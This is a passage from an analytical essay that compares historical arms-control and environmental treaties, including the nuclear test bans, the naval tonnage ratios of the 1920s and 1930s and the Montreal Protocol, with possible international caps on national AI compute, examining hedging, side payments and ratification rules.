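Washington tried to win French consent to a test ban. In June 1963 the American ambassador told Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, that Kennedy would take account of "the needs of France" if it joined a ban. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Couve found the phrase interesting. Speaking personally, the ambassador added that the United States might discuss making up for the technical progress France would lose by not testing.

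American officials disagreed about going further. John McCone, the CIA director, wanted to approach de Gaulle through the two countries' atomic energy agencies before de Gaulle committed himself in public. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), McCone predicted that the test ban negotiations would otherwise "go out the window". George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed any nuclear offer. He argued in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* that the Soviets wanted the treaty too much to abandon it over a French test.

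Ball thought the assistance itself would cause more trouble. He expected China to press Moscow for the same help, West Germany to resent giving up nuclear weapons for good while its neighbour received American assistance, and other allies to conclude that being rude to the Americans worked. These objections apply to any inducement given to a holdout, because others will then ask for the same, including those who had been willing to join without one.

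Kennedy's offer was vague. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, he said that his government would "explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary. His ambassador delivered the letter on 25 July, four days before de Gaulle's public refusal. On 1 August, Kennedy hinted that he wanted French cooperation in NATO's nuclear defence in return, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*.

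Washington and de Gaulle probably could not have reached a deal. A memorandum written a week later, *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (Ball, 1963), suggested that de Gaulle would accept help only if it came without political conditions. De Gaulle wanted a bomb that France could use when it disagreed with Washington, which a bomb committed to NATO would not allow. Ball was also right about the treaty, which survived every French test.

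### How much Britain changed

British governments believed that the bomb kept them at the "top table" of diplomacy, according to the publisher's summary of *British Nuclear Weapons and the Test Ban 1954–1973* (Walker, 2010). Macmillan fought hard to keep an independent deterrent while campaigning for a test ban, which *The Search for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a chapter on the period, calls a paradox. Part of the explanation is that Britain could get from the Americans some of what it would otherwise have learned from testing. In August 1958 Eisenhower agreed to give Britain information on weapon designs, which also secured its participation in the test moratorium. France did not receive an offer in return for its consent until five years later.

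Macmillan used his position energetically, sending Kennedy a 13-page letter in March 1963 on how to break the deadlock. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes it at length. He suggested a meeting of the three leaders or a personal emissary to Khrushchev, perhaps Harriman or Robert Kennedy, who might find out whether Khrushchev would settle for about five inspections. Harriman did go to Moscow that summer, but by then the talks were about a treaty without inspections.

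Historians give Macmillan a real share of the credit for the treaty. Burr and Montford attribute the revival of the talks to secret messages among the three leaders, followed by a conciliatory speech from Kennedy in June. The description of Oliver's *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1961-63* credits the treaty to the diplomacy of both Western leaders. However, Holt (2005) argues in *Lord Home and Anglo-American Relations, 1961-1963* that the foreign secretary had to hold Macmillan back from some initiatives that might have damaged the alliance.

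Britain had less visible influence on the terms. An American scientist had noticed as early as 1958 that the British would accept much weaker inspections than the Americans, but their flexibility didn't produce a complete ban. In Moscow, Harriman settled with Khrushchev how to treat France, though American records focus on the American envoy and may understate what Hailsham did. Britain's seat gave it some influence, but mostly over when and how the superpowers talked.

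Britain's bomb doesn't fully explain that influence. It made Britain one of the countries that a test ban had to bind, but Macmillan also had a close ally in Kennedy, who read his letters. France had a bomb too, but it took no part in the Moscow talks because it wouldn't accept their purpose. Canada had no nuclear weapons program but still had some influence. Kennedy supported reopening a wider disarmament conference that summer largely because Canada and others asked for it, although the Soviets wanted a delay.

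### Which of them today's AI programs resemble

Britain's nuclear program was mature enough to survive a test ban, and American designs further reduced what Britain would lose by accepting one. France and China still needed tests to complete their programs. Most national AI programs today are at a similar stage to the French and Chinese nuclear programs of 1963, or an earlier one, since none outside the United States and China has clearly reached the frontier.

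Governments whose AI programs trail the leaders won't necessarily oppose every limit. A high compute cap might restrain only the leaders for the first several years, whereas the 1963 treaty banned tests that France was about to carry out. A cap as low as MIRI's would stop the followers at once, and they could fairly repeat China's complaint that those who already had the technology were shutting others out.

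Whether a government would accept a limit would depend largely on why it is building. Leicht argues for a frontier system much as de Gaulle argued for a bomb, on the grounds that a country can't trust an ally's protection and so needs something the ally doesn't control. The Fable 5 restriction strengthened that motive. Governments that build for this reason are the most likely to refuse a limit, and offering to rent them American models in exchange for accepting one would repeat Kennedy's mistake with de Gaulle.

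The British precedent suggests a better side payment, because Britain received designs it could keep. The equivalent in AI would be handing over a model's weights, so that nobody else could later switch the model off. The United States would find this hard to offer in a treaty premised on the danger of such models, and other governments would soon ask for the same, as Ball warned about France.

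## Caps that fix a ranking, from battleships to AI chips

France and China refused the 1963 test ban because it would have stopped them while they were still behind. A government that expects a limit can also build before it takes effect. If negotiators base each country's allowance on what it already has, a country that builds early gets a larger one. A bigger program may also make other countries reluctant to go ahead without its owner, which can then ask for payment to join. If this hedging argument is right, talk of compute caps could lead governments to start some of the programs that make a cap harder to agree on.

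The incentive depends on how the cap treats new building. In an invented example, a state can add a data centre for 100. The data centre is worth 80 if no cap ever comes, so the state wouldn't normally build it. With probability p a cap does come, and scarcity then makes a permitted data centre worth 160. If the cap recognises a share a of what the state has just built, the data centre is worth on average

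80(1 − p) + 160ap.

If a is 1, the state should build once it thinks a cap is more than 25 per cent likely. If a is one half, the average is 80 whatever the odds of a cap, and the state doesn't build. If a is 0, meaning the cap ignores recent building, the data centre becomes a worse investment as the cap becomes more likely.

It is hard to prove that a government hedged, because it may want the ships, chemicals or chips for their own sake. A well-timed buildup only suggests the motive. Documenting it requires someone in a position to know to say that the government was seeking a larger allowance or better terms in exchange for its consent.

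### The naval ratios of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that they stop immediately. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, 15 of them unfinished, and wanted limits based on each navy's existing strength. His experts counted each unfinished ship in proportion to the work already done on it, which favoured the United States because it had so many under construction.

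The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) set the final limits.

| Power | Position in the talks | Final limit (tons) | Share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed 500,000 for itself | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | Accepted equality with the United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | Wanted 70% of the US limit | 315,000 | 60% |
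| France | Wanted 350,000 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | Wanted equality with France | 175,000 | 33% |

The dispute over the Japanese battleship Mutsu comes close to hedging. Japan had commissioned her less than three weeks before the conference, but Hughes treated her as unfinished and wanted her scrapped. Japan insisted on keeping her. In return, according to the history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the Americans completed two ships that were over 90 per cent finished, and Britain got permission to build two new ones. The American, British and Japanese limits all rose by 5 per cent from Hughes's first proposal, which had given Japan 300,000 tons. Japan kept a fine battleship, but its limit stayed at 60 per cent of the American and British limits. It had laid the Mutsu's keel in 1918, long before anybody proposed a conference, so at most the conference led it to hurry the finishing work.

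Japan accepted the lower rank partly because the cap also held back the Americans. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, saw that a smaller American fleet would threaten Japan less in the Pacific. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku later defended the ratio, arguing that it restricted the other parties and that Japan couldn't win a building race with America. A follower can therefore want a cap if it expects to fall further behind without one.

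France mostly stopped building capital ships during the First World War so that it could supply its army, and a limit based on existing strength therefore penalised it. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, says France eventually agreed partly because of concessions on cruisers and submarines. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number a country could have, and it did not limit submarines.

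That gap gave early builders a better opportunity than the Mutsu had. When the powers met again in London in 1930 to limit cruisers, Japan had built or begun twelve heavy ones with an official tonnage of 108,400, and the treaty set its limit at exactly that figure. This was again about 60 per cent of the American limit, but the United States agreed to delay its last three ships, which left Japan above 70 per cent until the treaty expired. The cruisers clearly helped Japan's bargaining position. But its navy wanted them for a possible war with the United States, which is enough to explain why it built them, so we can only infer that Japan was also hedging.

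### Why France, Italy and Japan broke with the ratios

France and Italy signed the London treaty but refused its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France had reluctantly accepted equality with Italy in capital ships, and Italy now wanted it extended to every type. France replied that it had to defend an Atlantic coast and a large empire as well as the Mediterranean, so equal fleets would leave Italy stronger in the Mediterranean. France might have agreed in return for a British or American security guarantee, but neither government offered one.

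The other three went ahead, with an "escalator clause" that let a member exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding endangered it. All five did accept a halt on battleships. Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* barred them from starting replacements between 1931 and 1936, except for some French and Italian ships already due.

Germany gained most from building outside the Washington system. The 1919 peace treaty had left it a few old battleships, and it was openly rearming by 1935, when Britain agreed to a German fleet 35 per cent the size of its own. Based on Britain's 1922 allowance, that meant about 184,000 tons of capital ships, more than France had. Germany wanted a navy for its own sake, but other governments could see that it had obtained a higher limit by breaking the old one.

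Japan left because of the ranking. Many of its naval officers had never accepted 60 per cent, and after the army seized Manchuria in 1931 the government became much less interested in cooperation. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. At the next London conference it demanded the same upper limit for every power and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused.

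The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty that limited the size of each ship but not the size of fleets. The text at the National Library of New Zealand limits battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but allows 16-inch guns if a Washington power fails to join. Japan did not join, so the higher gun limit applied. The veto hypothesis fits Japan better than it fits France and Italy, which could stay out of the 1930 limits without ending them because the United States, Britain and Japan measured themselves mainly against each other. Nobody was willing to keep a limit on total tonnage without Japan.

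### Weighted consent in the Montreal Protocol

The same problem arose with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required rich countries to return to their 1986 levels and later halve them. Because 1986 was already over, building a new factory couldn't raise a country's allowance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also used a past date to decide which states counted as nuclear powers.

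The drafters made one exception, for the Soviet Union. A rich country could count factories still under construction if it had approved them by law before 1987, finished them by the end of 1990, and kept its consumption below 0.5 kilograms per person. The drafters thus gave credit for some unfinished factories to win a large producer's consent, but only for those the state had already committed to building.

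The entry-into-force rule also weighted countries by past use. According to UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from states that together made up two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Under such a rule, a single state can block a treaty only if its share is more than a third. The Washington treaty, by contrast, needed ratification by all five signatories, and France's slow ratification delayed its entry into force until August 1923.

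Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 per cent of the world's compute and China about 10 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule weighted by compute, the United States would pass the threshold alone and China would have no legal veto. At a threshold of 92 per cent, both would have a veto and nobody else would. Estimates of China's share vary too much to rely on exactly 92 per cent, but a weighted rule could confine the legal veto to the two leaders without naming them. The rule would also need to measure compute as of a past date, or governments could build more to gain votes.

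### The grace period and the fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay their cuts for ten years. Their allowance would then be their average use in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. This gave them a reason to increase their use before 1995, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

China and India used only a few per cent of the world's CFCs in 1986, but the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person would have allowed them a combined total of about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used then. Both were expanding production and stayed out of the agreement. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes.

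The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989 without China and India, but its members then used trade restrictions and money to draw them in. Members couldn't buy CFCs from non-members, and later restrictions covered goods containing CFCs, which threatened any non-member hoping to export refrigerators. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching from CFCs. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

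This is the best historical case for the claim that a growing program lets its owner demand more for agreeing, since the negotiators put a figure on the payment. It isn't good evidence that either country built capacity to gain that leverage. Chinese families were buying refrigerators in large numbers for the first time, so the government had reason to want more CFCs even without a treaty. The payment was also modest, and the holdouts didn't weaken the agreement. The London meeting that created the fund turned the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out.

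Developing countries also won a say over the money, with half the seats on the fund's executive committee. Later changes to the cuts needed a majority of rich members and a majority of developing members. Votes had previously been weighted by consumption, which made the treaty easier to start, but countries that joined later would not trust it until that rule was gone.

### Chinese refrigerants and a documented race for quotas

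The Kigali Amendment of 2016, a later addition to the protocol, provides clearer evidence of hedging. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced ozone-destroying gases but warm the climate. NRDC's *China Accepts Kigali Amendment, Will Phase Down HFCs* reports that China's limit depends on how much HFC it produced and used in 2020–22, plus an amount for its earlier use of the gases HFCs replaced. Chinese companies knew these dates years in advance.

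*A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), an article in the trade magazine China Chemical Reporter, reports that some producers built HFC plants faster to have them running before the baseline years and compete for larger quotas. These producers had seen prices rise when the government rationed the previous generation of refrigerants. In 2019, the industry added capacity for 170,000 tonnes a year of the three main gases. The article documents this motive only for companies.

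The Chinese government partly worked against them. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reports that the government banned new capacity for five common HFCs from January 2022, while the baseline period was still running and two years before China's own limit took effect. Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* argues that the final limit was still generous enough to let China increase its emissions.

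AI companies could behave the same way without any government planning it. A company that expected a cap on national compute, and expected its share to depend on the chips it already had, would have a reason to buy more before the cap took effect.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest thing so far to a global cap on national compute came from the United States, which needed no other country's consent. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely. Countries already under American arms embargoes, including China, remained cut off. Most other countries were in the second tier, which limited how many advanced chips each could import.

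The US export control agency set that limit at 790 million units of total processing performance per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s (BIS 2025). On the optimistic assumptions used earlier, 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks, but one of 10²⁷ would take nearly eight months. The limit allowed a modest national model but left very little room for a frontier program.

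Countries could get chips beyond the basic cap in several ways. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Small orders, of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, were exempt. Chips for data-centre companies that Washington had vetted didn't count against the country's cap either, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

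A national program didn't guarantee a place in the first tier. Of the ten countries with prominent programs, France, Canada, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea were in it, while India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland were not. New Zealand and Norway were in it without a comparable program. The analyst Antonia Hmaidi told Euronews (2025) that the choice of European countries was "baffling", though Washington might have left some out because they were less advanced in AI. Alliance with the United States fits the list better, but not perfectly, since Poland, a close military ally, was in the second tier.

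### How the second tier reacted

The rule split the European Union, putting ten members in the first tier and seventeen in the second. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, notes that the second tier included every country that had joined the Union since 2004. In Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who had led a state AI research centre, concluded that such countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence".

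Polish officials asked for fair treatment, according to Visegrad Insight's *Poland's AI Ambitions Curbed by US Chip Restrictions* (2025), which puts Poland's AI plan at €1.2 billion. The plan can't be counted as a response to the US chip rule, because the government announced it on 10 January, three days before the rule, according to Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025).

Industry experts quoted in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) warned that the limit could push countries towards Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that second-tier countries might build a mid-range set of AI technologies together, independent of both the United States and China. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, saw the rule as part of an American turn towards self-reliance that other countries were likely to copy.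 These are outsiders' predictions and interpretations, and none of the three sources quotes a government that started a program because of the rule.

Trade figures are the best sign that anyone rushed. Malaysia, a second-tier country, imported a record $2.74 billion worth of graphics processors in April 2025, the month before companies had to comply, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Taiwan's exports of likely AI chips to Malaysia were already surging by mid-April. A social media post from that time, quoted in 3DTested's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, suggested that buyers could be rushing to beat the deadline, or that the chips could be passing through Malaysia on their way elsewhere. Even a rush would show only that companies were stocking up on chips, not that a state had decided to train a frontier model.

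Bilal Baloch, a partner in an Abu Dhabi venture capital fund, estimates that Gulf sovereign wealth funds invested over $23 billion in AI and digital technology in 2025 (Atlantic Council, 2026). He interprets the spending as a way to gain room for manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing, and cites the chip controls and the Fable 5 restriction as warnings. He describes a wish for secure access rather than for a larger share under a future treaty, though the spending could also be read as a bid for that share.

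No government appears to have said publicly that it was building AI to get a better allowance under a cap. A government with that motive would have reason to hide it, because admitting it would encourage negotiators to choose an earlier baseline. But the stated motives, such as security of supply and domestic industry, are enough to explain the existing programs, and a binding compute cap has never looked likely enough to justify much investment. This motive is a more serious concern for the future, if talks begin and governments learn the baseline in advance.

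In May 2025, days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration continued to pursue restrictions on sales, but a draft from early 2026 based them on order size. It offered a simpler process for orders of up to 1,000 chips to any country, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*.

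### Caps that latecomers could accept

The simplest protection against hedging is a baseline year that has already passed, but this makes a cap less attractive to everyone who was behind in that year, as France was in 1922. Even with such a baseline, a laboratory that rushes to finish a large model before a pause still has the model afterwards, unless the agreement also limits its use.

A cap on the size of a single training run needs no national allowances, because the same limit applies to every country, however many chips it owns. The leaders would keep the models they already have, but a follower could keep building until it reached the same limit. Japan asked for a common upper limit of this kind in 1936. The United States and Britain refused because they would have lost their lead, and the leading AI powers might object for the same reason.

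If a treaty needs national limits, the lower ones can rise over time. Suppose the leaders' allowance stays at 100 while a follower's starts at 20 and rises by 10 a year. The follower reaches equality after eight years, and has less reason to build early because it will be allowed to build later. The Diffusion Rule had a rising limit for model weights, though not for chips. It exempted closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open model, so the exempt level would have risen as open models improved.

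Per-person limits are another way to leave room for growth, but the Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person worked only as a ceiling for light users. The world has about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly two for every thousand people. Equal shares per person would give India about 3 million, eleven times its present stock, but would require the United States to give up more than nine-tenths of its own, which no American government would accept.

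Countries can build less of their own if the leaders share what they produce. The Montreal Protocol let producers exceed their limit by up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing members. A factory that made 100 tonnes in 1986 could make 65 instead of 50 when the limit fell to half. An AI treaty could likewise let the leaders run extra compute for countries that gave up large programs. Frazier suggests tiered access, which would give more advanced technology to countries that accept more transparency and inspections. Governments that fear being cut off would want hardware or model weights they could keep, as Britain kept its American bomb designs.

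Paying countries to accept limits is harder for AI than it was for CFCs. The ozone fund could cover the extra cost of switching to another refrigerant, and the refrigerators still worked. A country that gives up a frontier model has no equivalent to switch to, and nobody knows what the model would have been worth. The payment rule also has to avoid rewarding whichever country makes the largest threat. Apart from the sum set aside for China and India, the ozone fund paid the conversion costs of any developing member that used little of the controlled chemicals per person. An AI fund could similarly pay for computing services according to a country's income and population, so that a government with a half-built laboratory would get no more than a similar country that had never started one.

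## The 1996 test ban, its seismologists and its 44 required ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, whereas the Montreal Protocol weighted ratifications by past use and so avoided naming countries. The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban in September 1996, and 179 states have ratified it, but it still isn't in force because nine of the 44 have not.

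The treaty's monitoring network is nevertheless nearly complete. Seismologists, many of them from countries that never had nuclear weapons, spent two decades designing and testing its core before diplomats agreed on the treaty.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Analysts locate the source by comparing when the first waves reach different stations. They need at least four stations because there are four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time. Depth alone rules out a bomb for many tremors, since nobody can bury one tens of kilometres down. For shallow events, analysts compare the strength of different kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault, which produces stronger surface waves for a tremor of the same size.

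Small explosions are harder to detect because wind, surf and traffic also shake the ground. An array, a group of sensors spread over a wide area, reduces this noise. Analysts align the recordings and add them together, so the signal grows while the noise partly cancels. If the noise at each sensor is independent, n sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, so 25 sensors improve it fivefold.

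No country could cover the world with its own stations, and governments never built the monitoring posts that scientists proposed in Geneva in 1958.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts went on meeting in Geneva from time to time. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recalls that two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after a 1973 meeting that occasional talks would lead nowhere. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. Sweden formally proposed one to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, which set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. (Console, an Italian seismologist, belonged to the group, so his account is a friendly one.)

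Swedes chaired it throughout, first Ulf Ericsson and, after his death in 1982, Dahlman. Frode Ringdal of Norway became its scientific secretary, although Norway wasn't a member of the Geneva forum and took part by invitation.

The experts planned a system of seismic stations, communication lines and data centres. In the early version, analysts at each station read the recordings by eye and reported a few numbers for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. They sent these by telex over the lines that national weather services used. The full recordings contained much more information but were far too large to send this way.

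Three worldwide trials followed, mostly using natural earthquakes. The first, in 1984, pooled the short reports. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings as well. The second trial did this in 1991, over faster links that included satellites. Telex would have taken more than three days to send the 3.1 megabytes that the 1991 system carried in a day. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results.

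For the third trial, which began in January 1995, the experts replaced the four centres with a single prototype centre in Arlington. The changes suggest they had learned that short reports left out too much and that several centres were more cumbersome than one. The plan called for 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones, and more than 50 countries took part. By February 2000 the Arlington centre had catalogued 99,212 events, over 50 a day.

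The third trial was therefore running while diplomats negotiated the treaty. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, they were to take the group's work into account. They adopted its seismic network and added three others on the same model to detect underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material. Seismic waves can't show whether a large explosion was nuclear or chemical, but radioactive particles and gases can. The transfer of the prototype's software to the treaty's data centre in Vienna ended in 2002.

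### What Sweden and Norway brought

Sweden is an ambiguous test of whether expertise requires a weapons program, because it studied how to build a nuclear bomb after 1945 and abandoned the idea in the late 1960s. Much of that work was done at the defence research establishment that later employed Dahlman and Israelsson. Supporters of the broker hypothesis could reasonably argue that the old program left behind a well-funded institute and a government used to thinking about nuclear tests.

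Norway is a clearer test case because it never had such a program. Its seismic array, NORSAR, dates from a 1968 agreement with the United States, which wanted to detect Soviet tests from nearby. In an early brochure, NORSAR described its site as far from major earthquake zones and its detection as excellent across most of the northern hemisphere. One of its researchers, Svein Mykkeltveit, later helped lead the planning for the third trial. Norway had a well-placed, seismically quiet site, funding from an ally and people who worked on the problem for decades.

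Japan, Canada, Italy and West Germany also sent leading seismologists, though they had no nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers contributed a great deal too, especially the United States, which hosted the prototype centre. But the group needed people who could measure explosions, and a country could train them without setting off any. AI verification may be harder to learn without building models.

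The experts' success did little to bring governments to an agreement. Their group had existed for almost 18 years when negotiations opened in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia, France and the United States had suspended testing. Sweden submitted a draft treaty with an easier entry-into-force rule than the one the negotiators chose.

### Who wanted the strict rule

The dispute over ratification was mostly about India, Pakistan and Israel. All three had nuclear weapons or the means to make them, and none had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. The fullest account is Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). She had campaigned for a test ban and reported on the talks from Geneva, and she openly criticises the result.

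Russia, Britain and China insisted that the treaty should not take effect until India, Pakistan and Israel had joined. They saw the test ban mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and thought it would do little if it didn't bind the countries most likely to start testing. Britain also thought Pakistan could safely sign a treaty that wouldn't bind it until India joined, which would leave India embarrassingly alone outside. Pakistan and Egypt supported the strict rule, Pakistan because of India and Egypt because of Israel. Most countries without nuclear weapons wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications, regardless of which countries ratified.

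In March 1996, Britain floated the direct option of requiring ratification only from the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan. India and Israel objected to being singled out. Japan and South Africa feared that grouping those three states with the five would seem to recognise them as nuclear powers. The negotiators therefore needed a longer list based on a neutral-sounding principle.

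In May the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, listed 37 countries in his draft because each would host a primary seismic station or a laboratory for radioactive samples. This exposed the scientists' network to the diplomats' dispute. India had taken part in the expert group since its first session, but on 26 June it withdrew all its stations from the planned system. According to Johnson, the British scientists who had helped design the network were among those who most regretted their government's formula.

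Ramaker then turned to reactors as a criterion. The final list has 44 states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament (the Geneva forum under a later name) in June 1996 and appeared on international lists of countries with power or research reactors. A reactor can produce plutonium, so owning one suggests that a country could build a bomb, but this measure is very rough because the list includes Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire.

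On 20 June he had also proposed letting the treaty take effect after five years with any 75 ratifications, even if some listed states still refused. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the proposal. President Clinton reportedly persuaded the British prime minister to be more flexible at the end of that month, but the new instructions reached Geneva too late.

Some of the insistence on India's consent may have been a bluff. Johnson reports that a former American official remembered a Russian message suggesting that the five recognised nuclear powers could sign a treaty by themselves if the talks failed. If the official remembered correctly, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India's consent.

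### India's refusal and the vote in New York

According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, India refused mainly because of the entry-into-force rule and because the nuclear powers had not committed to disarm by a set date. India argued that without such a date, a test ban would freeze countries at different levels and keep the leaders ahead. China, which did not yet have a bomb, had made much the same complaint in 1963.

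Many diplomats doubted that India was sincere, because it wouldn't help other non-aligned countries get stronger disarmament language into the preamble. India had tested a device in 1974 and its nuclear scientists wanted to test again. A new government reportedly authorised tests in May 1996 but lost power after 12 days. All this fits the veto hypothesis, since India was partway through a program that the treaty would have halted.

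But India did not ask for a veto over the treaty. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that countries which insisted on listing India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". In August she proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough. India would still have stayed out, but the treaty could have taken effect without it.

China got better treatment than India. After Ramaker had declared the text final, the United States secured China's support by agreeing to change it so that an inspection would need approval from at least 30 members of the treaty's executive council. Indian newspapers concluded that negotiators would reopen a treaty for a recognised nuclear power but not for India.

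The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, so India was able to block the text there. On 22 August, India stopped the conference from sending even a procedural report to the UN General Assembly. That afternoon, Belgium's ambassador asked during a speech of thanks for the text to be issued as an official document, and the president agreed before anyone objected. Australia then submitted the treaty to the General Assembly, where India had only one vote. With 127 co-sponsors, Australia had enough support to defeat any amendment.

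On 10 September the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Australia, which had no nuclear weapons, had got round India's veto in Geneva in less than three weeks by taking the text to New York. But the same text required 44 listed states to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force, so any one of them could still block it.

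### The count after thirty years

Tonga joined the treaty in July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine countries whose ratifications are still needed for the treaty to take effect.

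| Countries on the list of 44 | Ratified | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with nuclear weapons | 2: Britain and France | 7: United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| 35 without | 33 | 2: Egypt and Iran |

States with nuclear weapons are clearly more likely to refuse the treaty. But of the five governments that pushed hardest for the strict rule or supported those that did, only Britain has a ratification in force. Egypt and China signed but have not ratified. Contrary to the British theory, Pakistan never signed, and said it would wait until its regional situation allowed it to.

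The United States signed on the first day, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position. The Arms Control Association points out that Russia is still a signatory and so must not act against the treaty's purpose. None of the 44 required countries has ratified since Indonesia in 2012, so Russia's withdrawal reduced the number that have.

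### What works without entry into force

Over 90 per cent of the monitoring network's 337 planned facilities are ready, according to Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). He adds that Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities around the time it withdrew its ratification, and still sends data to Vienna. Twenty stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although only about 60 per cent of the system existed then.

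Inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, so for now they can only rehearse, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in late 2026. Funding is another weakness. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports that some countries are behind on their contributions while the budget stays flat.

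Countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests by 1996, and they have carried out fewer than a dozen since. North Korea conducted six of those, and India and Pakistan conducted the others in 1998. The treaty is only part of the reason, because several moratoria came before it and the older nuclear powers had enough data to rely increasingly on computer simulation. Still, it set a permanent standard where there had been only a temporary halt, and its monitoring network makes a test of any significant size very hard to hide.

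That restraint now looks less secure. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Pentagon to test "on an equal basis". Both countries deny the charge, and Russia said it would test only if the United States tested first. Inspections might help settle such a dispute, but all three governments are among those preventing the inspection rules from taking effect.

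### How a capability became a veto

India refused the treaty because of its nuclear program. Its refusal could keep the treaty from taking effect because the negotiators had given India a legal veto by putting it on the list of states that had to ratify. India's tests in 1998 provoked Pakistan to test, but none of the five recognised powers resumed testing, not even China, which had insisted on binding India. India could therefore break the proposed ban without ending the five powers' restraint.

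Other rules proposed in Geneva would have given different results, assuming the same countries had ratified.

| Proposed rule | Who proposed it | Result with today's ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | In force |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | In force |
| Any 65 states | India, in August 1996 | In force |
| 40 states, including the five recognised powers | Sweden, in 1993 | Blocked by the United States, Russia and China |
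| 44 named states | Adopted in the final text | Blocked by nine states |

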